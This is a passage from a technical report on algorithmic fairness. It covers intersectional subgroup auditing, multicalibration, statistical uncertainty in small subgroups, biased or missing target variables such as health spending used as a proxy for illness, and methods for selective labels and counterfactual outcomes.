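| | Men | Women | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An analyst who compares only the races or only the sexes finds no gap. D is independent of race and of sex, but race and sex together determine it completely. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Comparing only qualified people by race or by sex would also miss the gap. If half the people in each cell would succeed in the job, the true positive rate is 50 percent for each race and each sex, but either 100 or 0 percent in each cell.

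Real procedures are rarely so extreme, but single-attribute rates can still fail to show differences between combined groups. For example, the four groups might be equal in size, with a selection rate of 50 percent for each race and each sex. If the employer selects 40 percent of Black women, it must then select 60 percent of Black men, 60 percent of white women and 40 percent of white men. With matching changes in the other three groups, the rates by race and by sex would be the same if it selected 50 percent of Black women, or none.

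The best-known measurement of such a pattern is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested commercial programs from Microsoft, Face++ and IBM that guess whether a face is male or female. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent of a widely used set of test photographs, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own set, showing 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist classified their skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker. The smallest of the four subgroups, darker-skinned women, had about 270 people. The table gives the share of faces each program misclassified.

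| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's program was wrong about 20.3 percent of all women and 22.4 percent of all darker-skinned people, both far below its 34.7 percent error rate for darker-skinned women. Chance cannot explain differences this large, because the sampling error is about 6 points either way even in the smallest subgroup.

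These figures describe software from 2017. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Face++ and 17.0 percent for IBM. It was 31.4 percent for Amazon and 22.5 percent for Kairos, which the original study had not tested. This suggests that publicly naming the companies had an effect. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 programs for a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, though the most accurate programs showed much smaller differences.

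### Searching a very large number of subgroups

Buolamwini and Gebru knew which four cells they wanted to compare, but an auditor with thirty yes-or-no attributes has more than a billion cells and no list of which ones to compare. Kearns and colleagues therefore ask for fairness over a whole collection of subgroups at once. For each subgroup, they multiply its share of the population by the distance between its selection rate and the overall rate. A procedure passes if this product is at most a chosen limit, γ (gamma), for every subgroup in the collection. In the four-cell example, Black women are 0.25 of the applicants and their selection rate is 0.5 below the overall rate, so the product is 0.125. A version for false positives multiplies the distance between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall false positive rate by the share of the population that is in the subgroup and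 has Y = 0.

The collection cannot include every possible set of people, because an auditor could then take any procedure that makes mistakes, group together after the fact the people it was mistaken about, and call the procedure "unfair" to them. Kearns and colleagues limit the collection to subgroups with a simple definition, such as a combination of attribute values, or everyone for whom a weighted sum of attributes exceeds some number. With that limit, a large enough sample gives reliable estimates of the products for all the subgroups at once.

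Finding the worst subgroup is still computationally hard. If a subgroup has an unusual selection rate, knowing who belongs to it helps an auditor guess the decisions. In the four-cell example, an auditor who guesses "rejected" for Black women and "selected" for everyone else is correct for 750 of the 1,000 applicants, compared with 500 for one who ignores race and sex. So a search for an unfairly treated subgroup is a search for a simple rule that predicts decisions from protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that the reverse also holds, so a method guaranteed to find unfair subgroups would also solve the general problem of learning such rules, known as weak agnostic learning. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm solves that problem quickly on all data, even when the rules are simple combinations of attributes.

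In practice, ordinary learning methods often find good rules anyway, so an auditor can use them to search for badly treated subgroups. Anyone can confirm by counting that a subgroup the method finds is badly treated, but such a subgroup may still exist when the method finds none.

Kearns and colleagues also trained a model under this constraint, as a game between two programs. One chooses a classifier with few errors, the other finds the subgroup with the largest violation, and the first then chooses again with a penalty for that subgroup's violation. After thousands of rounds, the average of the classifiers comes close to the best one that satisfies the limit. They used data on 1,994 US communities, with 18 protected attributes such as the racial make-up of the residents and of the police, to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime. Always guessing "low" is wrong 30 percent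 of the time. The trained classifiers ranged from about 21 percent error with no measured unfairness to about 12 percent error with a product of 0.025. The experiment shows that the method runs and that reducing unfairness increased error on these data, but each record describes a town rather than a person, and the researchers measured the results on the same records they had trained on.

Himmelreich and colleagues object to multiplying the difference in rates by the subgroup's size, because it lowers the standard for small subgroups. If the limit is 0.01, a subgroup with less than 1 percent of the population passes whatever happens to its members, since its rate cannot differ from the overall rate by more than 1. One percent of the US population is more than three million people. They also show that a model can pass because the developer has little data on a minority. Suppose a model is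 correct for 85 percent of people overall and 15 percent of a minority that makes up 1 percent of the data. The product is 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007, and the model passes. If the developer collects more data and the minority's share rises to 20 percent, the product is 0.14 and the same model fails. An auditor could avoid this by using the subgroup's share of the population instead of its share of the data, but the smallest subgroups would still have no protection. Kearns and colleagues include the size because nobody can estimate a tiny subgroup's rate precisely.

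### Multicalibration

The same idea applies to scores. Calibration by group holds if, in every group, a share r of the people scored r have Y = 1. This is a weak requirement when there are only a few large groups. A lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying. The scores would be calibrated, but if that average fell below the lender's cutoff, reliable borrowers in the community would get no loans. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduces multicalibration, which requires calibration, up to a small tolerance, in every subgroup of a large collection. The subgroups may overlap, and their definitions need not mention a protected attribute.

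The way to achieve it is to check and correct repeatedly. Suppose a model gives all 1,000 members of group b in the hiring trial a score of 0.3, their base rate. Suppose also that 200 of them have finished an apprenticeship, and that 140 of those 200 would succeed, compared with 160 of the other 800.

1. The program compares scores with outcomes in each subgroup, separately for each score. Among apprentices scored 0.3, 70 percent succeed.
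2. It corrects the largest discrepancy by changing those 200 scores to 0.7.
3. It checks again. The members of group b who still have a score of 0.3 are now the other 800, and 20 percent of them succeed, so the program changes their scores to 0.2.
4. It stops when no subgroup in the collection is off by more than the tolerance.

An employer who hires people with scores of at least 0.5 would have hired nobody from group b before the corrections, and would hire the 200 apprentices afterwards. The process has to end because each correction makes the scores more accurate. The two corrections reduce the sum of squared differences between scores and outcomes by 200 × 0.4² = 32 and 800 × 0.1² = 8, from 210 to 170, and the sum cannot fall below zero. For the same reason, multicalibration reduces accuracy very little, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that one can always find multicalibrated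 scores that are almost as accurate as the best model in any chosen class.

The method can need a lot of data and computation. In their theorem, the number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so adding subgroups requires few extra people. Halving the size of the smallest subgroup multiplies the number needed by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. Part of this requirement arises because the method reuses the same data after each correction, which can fit the scores to chance patterns in the sample. The computation is in general as hard as the audit of Kearns and colleagues. The method can also use only the information in the data, so if the file for group b has no column for apprenticeships, the score of 0.3 stays the same.

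For years few companies used multicalibration. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, explain in *MCGrad* that earlier methods made developers list the subgroups by hand, ran slowly, and could make predictions worse. Their method needs only a list of attributes. It fits decision trees, which split people by their attributes and current score, to find groups whose scores differ from their outcomes. It corrects the scores and repeats the process until the error on held-out data stops falling. Meta uses it on hundreds of models. In live tests on 27 of them, it beat a standard correction, which fits one curve to everyone, on 24. These tests measured overall prediction quality, so they show that multicalibration is practical at scale but provide little evidence about how particular groups fared.

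### How uncertain small subgroups are

In the trial, group b's true positive rate of 0.8 rests on the 300 members who would succeed. The usual 95 percent interval for a rate p measured on n people is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

which gives 0.8 ± 0.045 for group b. If the analyst divides group b into ten cells with 30 qualified members each, every cell with a measured rate of 0.8 has an interval of about 14 points either way, from 66 to 94 percent. The formula is rough for so few people, and a better one, the Wilson interval, gives 63 to 91 percent. For the gap between two such cells the margin is about 20 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many people, and at a base rate of 0.3 an employer has to hire and rate about 100 people to find 30 who succeed. Errors in recording A also do more harm here, because a few misfiled people are a larger part of a small cell.

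Testing many subgroups produces more false alarms. If a procedure treats all 2,592 European subgroups alike, testing each one at the 5 percent level will still flag about 130 of them.

One remedy is to merge cells, for example by ignoring age. This gives more precise estimates for broader groups, but can bring back the problem of the four-cell example. Partial pooling is a compromise that keeps the cells but pulls each estimate toward the overall rate, most strongly for small cells. Suppose the test selects 18 of a cell's 30 qualified members, or 60 percent, when the overall rate is 80 percent. Adding 20 imaginary qualified members, selected at the overall rate, gives (18 + 16) / 50 = 68 percent. The estimates become steadier on average, but a cell that really does fare badly will look better than it is.

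Many auditors instead set a minimum size and leave out smaller subgroups. New York City's rules for audits of hiring software require figures for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity, but let the auditor exclude a category with less than 2 percent of the data from the comparison between categories. The published summary must give the number of applicants in that category and their selection or scoring rate, so readers can make the comparison themselves.

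In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose choosing the method according to the size of the subgroup. They count the people selected and rejected inside the subgroup and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a Wald test, which divides the gap in selection rates by its standard error. Otherwise they use a Bayesian estimate. It starts by treating every possible split of people among the four categories as equally likely, updates this on the data, draws many plausible splits and calculates the gap for each. They report a violation only if zero falls outside the middle 95 percent of these gaps.

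They compared their test with the common practice of flagging any gap above 10 points. They trained models on twenty random splits each of COMPAS, which contains records on criminal defendants, and Adult, which contains census records on income. For one small COMPAS subgroup, the 10-point limit flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same answer in all of them. In a large Adult subgroup, the gap was under 10 points, and only their test detected it.

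The test can miss disadvantage in small subgroups. When a procedure rejects 90 percent of all applicants, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the test can detect a disadvantage, because the chance of 35 rejections in a row at that rate is about 2.5 percent. An employer with a popular vacancy could therefore turn down all 30 Black women who apply without failing this audit. Ferrara (2026), in the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the smallest gap that a test can detect at a given size the resolution limit. A result of "no violation" below that limit is not evidence of fairness. In very large subgroups, by contrast, even a trivial gap will be statistically significant. The test also examines one subgroup at a time, so an audit of many subgroups needs a further correction for false alarms.

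*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) brings the same concern to scores. It notes that a leading multicalibration method had been tried with at most three attributes, or about 14 to 28 subgroups. The paper proposes checking every subgroup in the dataset, using a Bayesian test of the scores against the observed sample instead of a fixed tolerance.

### Summarising many subgroups

An auditor with dozens of rates usually reports one number. The common choices are the largest gap between two subgroups, the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest, and the rate of the worst-off subgroup. These measures can rank the same procedures differently, as in these invented true positive rates for three tests.

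| Test | Rates in four subgroups | Largest gap | Ratio, lowest to highest | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90%, 85%, 80%, 70% | 20 points | 0.78 | 70% |
| Q | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 0 points | 1.00 | 60% |
| R | 10%, 9%, 8%, 5% | 5 points | 0.50 | 5% |

Q is the best by gap and by ratio, though every subgroup does better under P. R has a smaller gap than P but a much worse ratio. Ratios suit low rates, where a gap of a few points can mean that one group's chances are half of another's. The four-fifths rule in US employment law uses a ratio. But a ratio depends on what the analyst counts. R misses between 90 and 95 percent of the qualified people in each subgroup, so the ratio of the shares it misses is 0.95, while the ratio of the shares it finds is 0.5. Differential fairness, a measure from Foulds and colleagues, uses ratios for every pair of subgroups. A limit that holds across all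 the subgroups also holds for single attributes, because the rate for all women, for example, is an average of the rates for the subgroups of women and so lies within their range.

Noise inflates the gap and the ratio. If ten cells have 30 qualified members each and a test selects 80 percent of qualified people in all of them, the highest and lowest measured rates would still differ by about 22 points on average. Weighting by size reduces this but gives small groups little influence on the result, as Himmelreich and colleagues describe. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) makes the same point about scores. If the scores of a subgroup with 1 percent of the people are off by 0.4, they add only 0.004 to a size-weighted error. Tax and colleagues report the subgroup with the strongest statistical evidence of error, which may be a large subgroup with a small error.

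Himmelreich and colleagues prefer to ask whether every subgroup gets at least some minimum, and to decide in advance who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the minimum is a true positive rate of 70 percent and a subgroup has 30 qualified members. If the auditor presumes the test fair, it fails only if it selects 16 or fewer of the 30. If the auditor presumes it unfair, it passes only if it selects 25 or more. From 17 to 24 the verdict depends on the presumption, and collecting more data narrows that range. A developer who bears the burden of proof therefore has a reason to find more members of small groups.

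A floor of this kind doesn't compare subgroups with each other, and neither did some early testing criteria, which Hutchinson and Mitchell call non-comparative. Under Cleary's criterion, a test is biased against a subgroup if a regression line fitted to everyone consistently predicts lower results than the subgroup's members achieve. In 1973, Marshall Jones proposed checking whether a group's average predicted performance equals its average actual performance. He also proposed ranking people by score and by performance, then checking whether the group has the same share of the top places in both lists. If group b holds 20 of the top 100 places by test score and 35 of the top 100 by work a year later, the test underrates group b, regardless of how it treats the other groups.

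Hutchinson and Mitchell found no counterpart to these criteria among the independence conditions of machine learning. Multicalibration is similar in that it compares each subgroup's scores with that subgroup's own outcomes. It needs no reference group, so a chance result in the best-off subgroup cannot affect the assessment of the others. But it does not test whether differences in the outcomes are themselves fair. If supervisors underrate the work of group b, a test that perfectly predicts their ratings will pass.

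## Target variables: what is treated as ground truth

Most target variables are stand-ins for the quality of interest. The employer in the hiring trial wants capable machinists, but the Y in its files comes from supervisors' ratings. A rating records how the supervisor sees the work, which may differ from how good the work is.

| Setting | What the institution cares about | What it records as Y | What else affects the record |
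|---|---|---|---|
| College admission | Academic ability | First-year grades | Choice of courses, grading habits |
| Hiring | Job performance | Supervisor's rating | The supervisor's opinion of the worker |
| Pretrial release | New crimes | New arrests | Where the police patrol |
| Health care | Illness | Spending on care | Access to doctors |

Testing specialists call the target variable the criterion, and industrial psychologists call the difficulty of finding a good one the criterion problem. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) traces the discussion back to 1917. In 1950 Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor classified the faults a criterion can have. A criterion is deficient if it leaves out part of what matters, such as a machinist's attention to safety, and contaminated if something irrelevant affects it.

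The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024) gives an example of contamination. A supervisor learns that a worker got a top score on a reasoning test, and this affects how he later rates the worker's decisions. Suppose supervisors in the trial have seen the scores and, as a result, give satisfactory ratings to 50 of the 100 people in group a who passed the test but do poor work. Group a's measured positive predictive value rises from 80 to 90 percent, and its false positive rate falls from 20 to 11 percent. The test looks better than it is because its scores influenced the ratings used to evaluate it.

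Early work on test fairness mostly ignored bias in the target variable. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence that the test was biased against Black students. Later and larger studies found that Black students earned lower grades than their SAT scores predicted, which by Cleary's definition is a bias in their favor. But Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the SAT may instead be biased against Black students, with the grades even more biased against them. Regression analysis cannot distinguish these explanations because it treats the grades as ground truth.

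Thorndike objected in 1971 that the debate had taken the criterion to be "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". A relevant criterion measures what the institution cares about, a reliable one gives the same result if someone measures again, and an unbiased one has no errors that favor one group. His own proposal has the same problem, since it also relies on a count of the people who succeed. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* extends the objection to every method that relies on an outside criterion, including those of Thorndike, Darlington and Nancy Cole.

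*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) points out that when people label data for machine learning, each label reflects both the property being labeled and the labeler's perceptions and circumstances. It therefore treats labeling as a form of measurement, with errors to be modeled, rather than as a source of truth.

### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers run care management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The programs are expensive, so their operators use commercial software to choose candidates. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines one widely used product. Unlike most outside researchers, the team had access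 to the software's inputs, scores and target variable, and to data on the patients' later health.

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider patients above the 55th. The software did not use race, but Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

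The software was designed to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year, and its scores were close to calibrated by group for that target. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The bias arose because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a program that predicts spending accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for the spending gap, such as transport, time off work, mistrust of doctors and doctors' own perceptions of Black patients.

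To estimate how much this mattered, they simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained three new models that differed only in the target. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

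| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identify expensive and ill patients fairly well, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy could defend any of them. But the Black share of the group almost doubles from the first model to the last. Doctors, who had the final say over enrollment, corrected little of this. The patients they enrolled were 19.2 percent Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 percent.

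The software's maker repeated the analysis on its own national data, with 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The company and the researchers then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, without changing the features or the training method.

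The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for illness, because it counts only diagnosed conditions, and patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often for the same illness, the count understates how ill they are, and the true disparity may be larger than the study found. The laboratory results are less affected by this problem, but they exist only for patients who had the tests.

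After publication, the researchers offered developers free help in removing bias from health algorithms, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the software, asking it to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it. In 2021 Obermeyer and several co-authors published a playbook that advises organizations to write down each algorithm's ideal target beside its actual one. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. The rule requires providers to look for tools that use race as an input. That search would not have found Optum's software, although the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply to it.

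### Wrong entries in Y

Even a well-chosen target can contain recording errors. Suppose supervisors wrongly record a fifth of group b's successes as failures, at the same rate for people the test selected and people it rejected. The records then list 48 of the 240 successful people the test selected as failures, along with 12 of the 60 it rejected. The measured true positive rate stays at 0.80, going from 240/300 to 192/240, because the error removes the same fraction from both numbers. But the 48 selected people now count as false positives, so the measured false positive rate rises from 140/700 = 0.20 to 188/760 = 0.25, and the positive predictive value falls from 240/380 = 0.63 to 192/380 = 0.51.

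In the true data, the test satisfies separation because its decisions are unrelated to group among people with the same outcome. In the recorded data, it seems to select too many unsuitable people from group b. An employer who lowers group b's false positive rate to 20 percent to correct this has to reject about 73 more applicants from that group. If the employer picks them at random, about 46 would have succeeded in the job, and group b's true positive rate in the true data falls from 80 to 65 percent.

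Errors that favor nobody can also create a gap. Suppose supervisors record one outcome in ten wrongly, at random, in both groups.

| Record of Y | TPR, group a | TPR, group b | FPR, group a | FPR, group b | PPV, group a | PPV, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| A fifth of group b's successes recorded as failures | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
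| One outcome in ten wrong in both groups | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Random errors in the recorded outcomes make the test appear to miss more of the capable people in group b. A larger share of group b would really fail, so a larger share of its recorded successes are really failures, and the test rejected most of those people. Thorndike's demand for a reliable criterion therefore matters for fairness as well as accuracy.

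Fairness methods that rely on the faulty record tend to repeat its errors. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated lending with a target that was biased against one group. Requiring equal selection rates, which does not involve Y, removed the disparities in one version of the simulation, but only because that version added the bias in a simple way. Every other constraint failed because it depended on the biased target. More data may not help either. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that when a disadvantaged group's labels are even fairly weakly biased, the group can be better off if it is left out of the training data entirely. The damage was greatest in datasets whose other features predict group membership well, because a model can then learn to apply the bias to members of that group.

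A faulty target also changes which features are worth including. Police records are an example, because an arrest depends on both what a person did and how many officers were nearby. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 1,000 residents, 200 of whom offend every year. In the heavily policed one, officers arrest 60 percent of offenders and 15 percent of everyone else each year. In the lightly policed one, they arrest 30 percent of offenders and 2.5 percent of everyone else. The table follows the people arrested in the first year.

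| People with an arrest record | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Offend the next year | 120 of 240 (50%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Expected to be arrested the next year | 90 of 240 (38%) | 18.5 of 80 (23%) |

A model whose only input is whether a person has a record gives all 320 people the same score. With the neighborhood as a second input, the model predicts arrests more accurately but gives higher scores to people in the heavily policed area, who are less likely to offend. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, derive a rule for such cases. Under this rule, a developer should leave out a feature if, given the other features, its correlations with the recorded target and the true outcome have opposite signs. The rule is hard to apply because nobody has measured the true outcome, so the developer has to judge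 the second sign from other evidence.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Outside the trial, the employer hires only the 880 applicants who pass the test and never learns how the other 1,120 would have worked. This problem, called selective labels, affects most institutions that select people. A bank sees repayment only on the loans it grants, and a court sees whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases him. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the problem. In one, the outcome exists but the institution cannot see it, as when a student rejected by one college graduates from another. In the other, the outcome never occurs, as with repayment of a loan the bank refused.

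Without the missing outcomes, the employer can still compare selection rates, which don't involve Y, and calculate the positive predictive value, because it sees the outcomes of everyone it selects. But the true positive rate also depends on how many of the people it rejected were capable. In group b that number could be anything from 0 to 620, so the true positive rate is between 240/860 = 28 percent and 100 percent. In group a it is between 44 and 100 percent. From these data alone, the employer cannot tell which group's capable members the test misses more often.

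Testing researchers met a related problem, called range restriction, when they calculated a test's validity, which is the correlation between its scores and the criterion. An employer can measure the criterion only for people it hired, most of whom scored well, and the correlation is weaker among people with similar scores. The US Army Air Forces tested this during the Second World War by sending more than 1,000 men to pilot training regardless of their test scores. Thorndike reported in a 1949 textbook that the correlation between the combined score and success in training was 0.64 among all the men and 0.18 among the 136 who would have met the later standard for admission.

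The usual remedy is a formula that estimates the correlation among all applicants from the correlation r among those hired:

corrected r = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If an employer hires the top half of applicants and their scores follow a bell curve, u is about 1.66, and a correlation of 0.33 among the hired becomes 0.50. The formula assumes that the employer chose people by test score alone and that score and criterion are linearly related, with equal scatter throughout. Comparing groups without a correction can mislead. If the correlation is 0.50 in both groups but the employer hires the top 50 percent of group a and the top 38 percent of group b, the correlation among the hired will be about 0.33 in group a and 0.30 in group b.

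Researchers still dispute how much to correct validity estimates. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) reviewed 85 years of studies and concluded that general mental ability was the most valid predictor for hiring people without experience in the job, with a corrected validity of 0.51. Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that the corrections were too large, because many studies had tested existing employees who had not been selected with the test, and estimated the validity at 0.31. Earlier, Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984), in *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982*, had found that studies of existing employees gave roughly the same validities as studies that tested applicants and measured the outcome later.

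Fairness researchers have used differences between human decision-makers to recover some of the missing outcomes. Suppose two managers each receive 100 applicants at random. The lenient manager hires 70, of whom 25 fail, and the strict one hires 50, of whom 14 fail. An analyst takes the lenient manager's 70 hires and removes the 20 with the lowest test scores. If 10 of the remaining 50 fail, the test has done better than the strict manager at the same hiring rate, and the analyst did not have to guess any outcomes. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 for judges' bail decisions. It works only if applicants are assigned to managers at random, and it cannot assess a rule that would hire more people than the most lenient manager does.

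In 2021, David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull estimated outcomes for a whole group. Suppose that in group b, managers who hire 40 percent of applicants see 45 percent of them succeed, those who hire 60 percent see 40 percent succeed, and those who hire 80 percent see 35 percent succeed. Extending the line to a manager who hires everyone gives a success rate of 30 percent, which is group b's base rate in the trial. The analyst can repeat the calculation for the applicants the test would select, then use the two success rates to work out the true positive rate. The method depends on the line staying straight beyond the most lenient manager. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied it to bail decisions in New York City and found that a prediction model discriminated against Black defendants although it did not use race.

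Applicants often were not assigned at random, and a manager may have seen something the files omit, such as nervousness in an interview. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether an analyst can still establish that some alternative rule is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group and fairness by the gap in selection rates.

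The answer depends on the worst case, in which every missing outcome agrees with the existing rule. Suppose the existing rule would reject 100 applicants with the same features, but managers hired 80 of them and 60 succeeded. In the worst case, the other 20 would all have failed. Hiring all 100 would still be right 60 times and wrong 40 times, so it is more accurate than rejecting them, however the other 20 would have done. If managers had hired only 40 and 35 had succeeded, hiring all 100 would be right 35 times and wrong 65 times in the worst case, so the data would not show whether hiring or rejecting them is more accurate. Liu and colleagues prove that if the existing rule fails the worst-case test across all features and both groups, one can construct a single new rule that makes fewer errors for both groups without widening the gap in selection rates.

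This result matters in US employment cases, where a test can be unlawful if the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative. But it requires the data to include some observed successes and some observed failures for every kind of applicant. An employer who follows the test strictly has no outcomes for low scorers, so the theorem does not apply. Liu and colleagues also consider the case where people with the same features are equally likely to have a recorded outcome whether or not they would succeed. Under this assumption, the 60 successes among 80 hires imply a success rate of 75 percent for all 100 applicants, and the analyst can calculate exact rates instead of ranges. A manager who hires based on an unrecorded interview violates the assumption.

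### Outcomes that the decision changes

Some decisions change the outcome, as when a school tutors the students it expects to drop out. The standard notation gives each person two potential outcomes, Y(0) if D = 0 and Y(1) if D = 1. The data contain only the one that matches the decision made. Selective labels are the special case in which one of the decisions leaves no outcome on record.

Let Y = 1 mean dropping out and D = 1 mean tutoring. In each of two groups, 100 students would drop out without tutoring, so Y(0) = 1 for all of them, and the school finds and tutors 80 of the 100. The tutoring keeps 60 of the 80 in school in group a, but only 20 in group b. In the school's records, group a has 40 dropouts, 20 of them tutored, so its measured true positive rate is 50 percent. Group b has 80 dropouts, 60 of them tutored, so its rate is 75 percent. The school found the same share of both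 groups and its tutoring worked better in group a, but an analyst comparing these rates would conclude that it overlooks students in group a.

Amanda Coston and colleagues proposed in 2020 that analysts calculate such rates with Y(0) instead of the recorded Y, which gives 80 percent for both groups here. Analysts then have to estimate Y(0) for the tutored students from similar students without tutoring, and the estimate is less accurate when those students are less similar. Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang (2023) define a criterion called principal fairness, which requires the decision to be unrelated to group among people with the same pair of potential outcomes. Students who would stay only with tutoring must then have the same chance of getting it in both groups, and so must students who would drop out either way.

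The distinction also applies to the health software. The hospital wanted to enroll the patients whom the program would help most, which depends on the difference between Y(1) and Y(0). As Obermeyer and colleagues explain, the industry avoids estimating this difference by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The researchers' new targets measure need better than spending does, but they rely on the same assumption, so a very ill patient would still rank high even if extra appointments could not improve their condition.

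In medicine, a prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. After a cardiac arrest, doctors who expect that a patient will not recover may withdraw life support, and the patient then dies. The death appears in the data as confirmation of the prediction, so a model trained on such data partly learns the doctors' pessimism. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore divides patients into certain and uncertain cases. It evaluates a model in the ordinary way on the certain cases, and for the uncertain ones it uses experts' judgments of what would have happened with continued treatment. These judgments are imperfect, and experts who share the bedside doctors' pessimism would reintroduce some of it into the target.

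### A deserved decision as the target

Institutions have records of past decisions for everyone, which is not true of outcomes. Developers therefore often train models to predict what managers decided, as Amazon's recruiting program did with old résumés, and the models learn the managers' prejudices. In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) propose a different target, the decision a person deserved given her actions, efforts or abilities. They call it the desert decision and treat the observed decision as an error-prone measurement of it. In this report, D is the observed decision and D* is the deserved one.

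Nobody can observe the deserved decision, D*, so the method needs three assumptions. D* must be independent of group among people with the same other features. The employer must never favor an undeserving person from the disadvantaged group or reject a deserving person from the advantaged group. The data must include a feature that predicts D* but has no effect on how unfairly the employer treats people.

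Zhang and colleagues test the method on the résumé experiment of Bertrand and Mullainathan, who had sorted their invented résumés into high and low quality. Quality serves as the extra feature. Let τ be the share of résumés of a given quality that deserve a callback, α the chance that an employer ignores a deserving résumé with a Black name, and β the chance that it calls back an undeserving one with a white name. Then

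callback rate for Black names = τ × (1 − α)

callback rate for white names = τ + β × (1 − τ)

With two levels of quality, there are four callback rates and four unknowns (α, β and a τ for each level). After allowing for the résumés' other features, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.6 percent of all decisions differed from the deserved one. Almost all the unfairness consisted of ignoring Black applicants, and it was concentrated among applications for sales representative jobs.

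If β is close to zero, the equations make the white callback rate the deserved rate. The unfair decisions are then the gap of 3.2 points among the half of résumés with Black names, or 1.6 percent of all résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so the difference between the two rates already showed this. The method adds only a breakdown by occupation and a definition of desert that amounts to how employers treated white applicants.

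The raw callback rates also fit the assumptions poorly.

| Résumé quality | White names | Black names | Shortfall for Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.50% | 6.19% | 27% |
| High | 10.79% | 6.70% | 38% |

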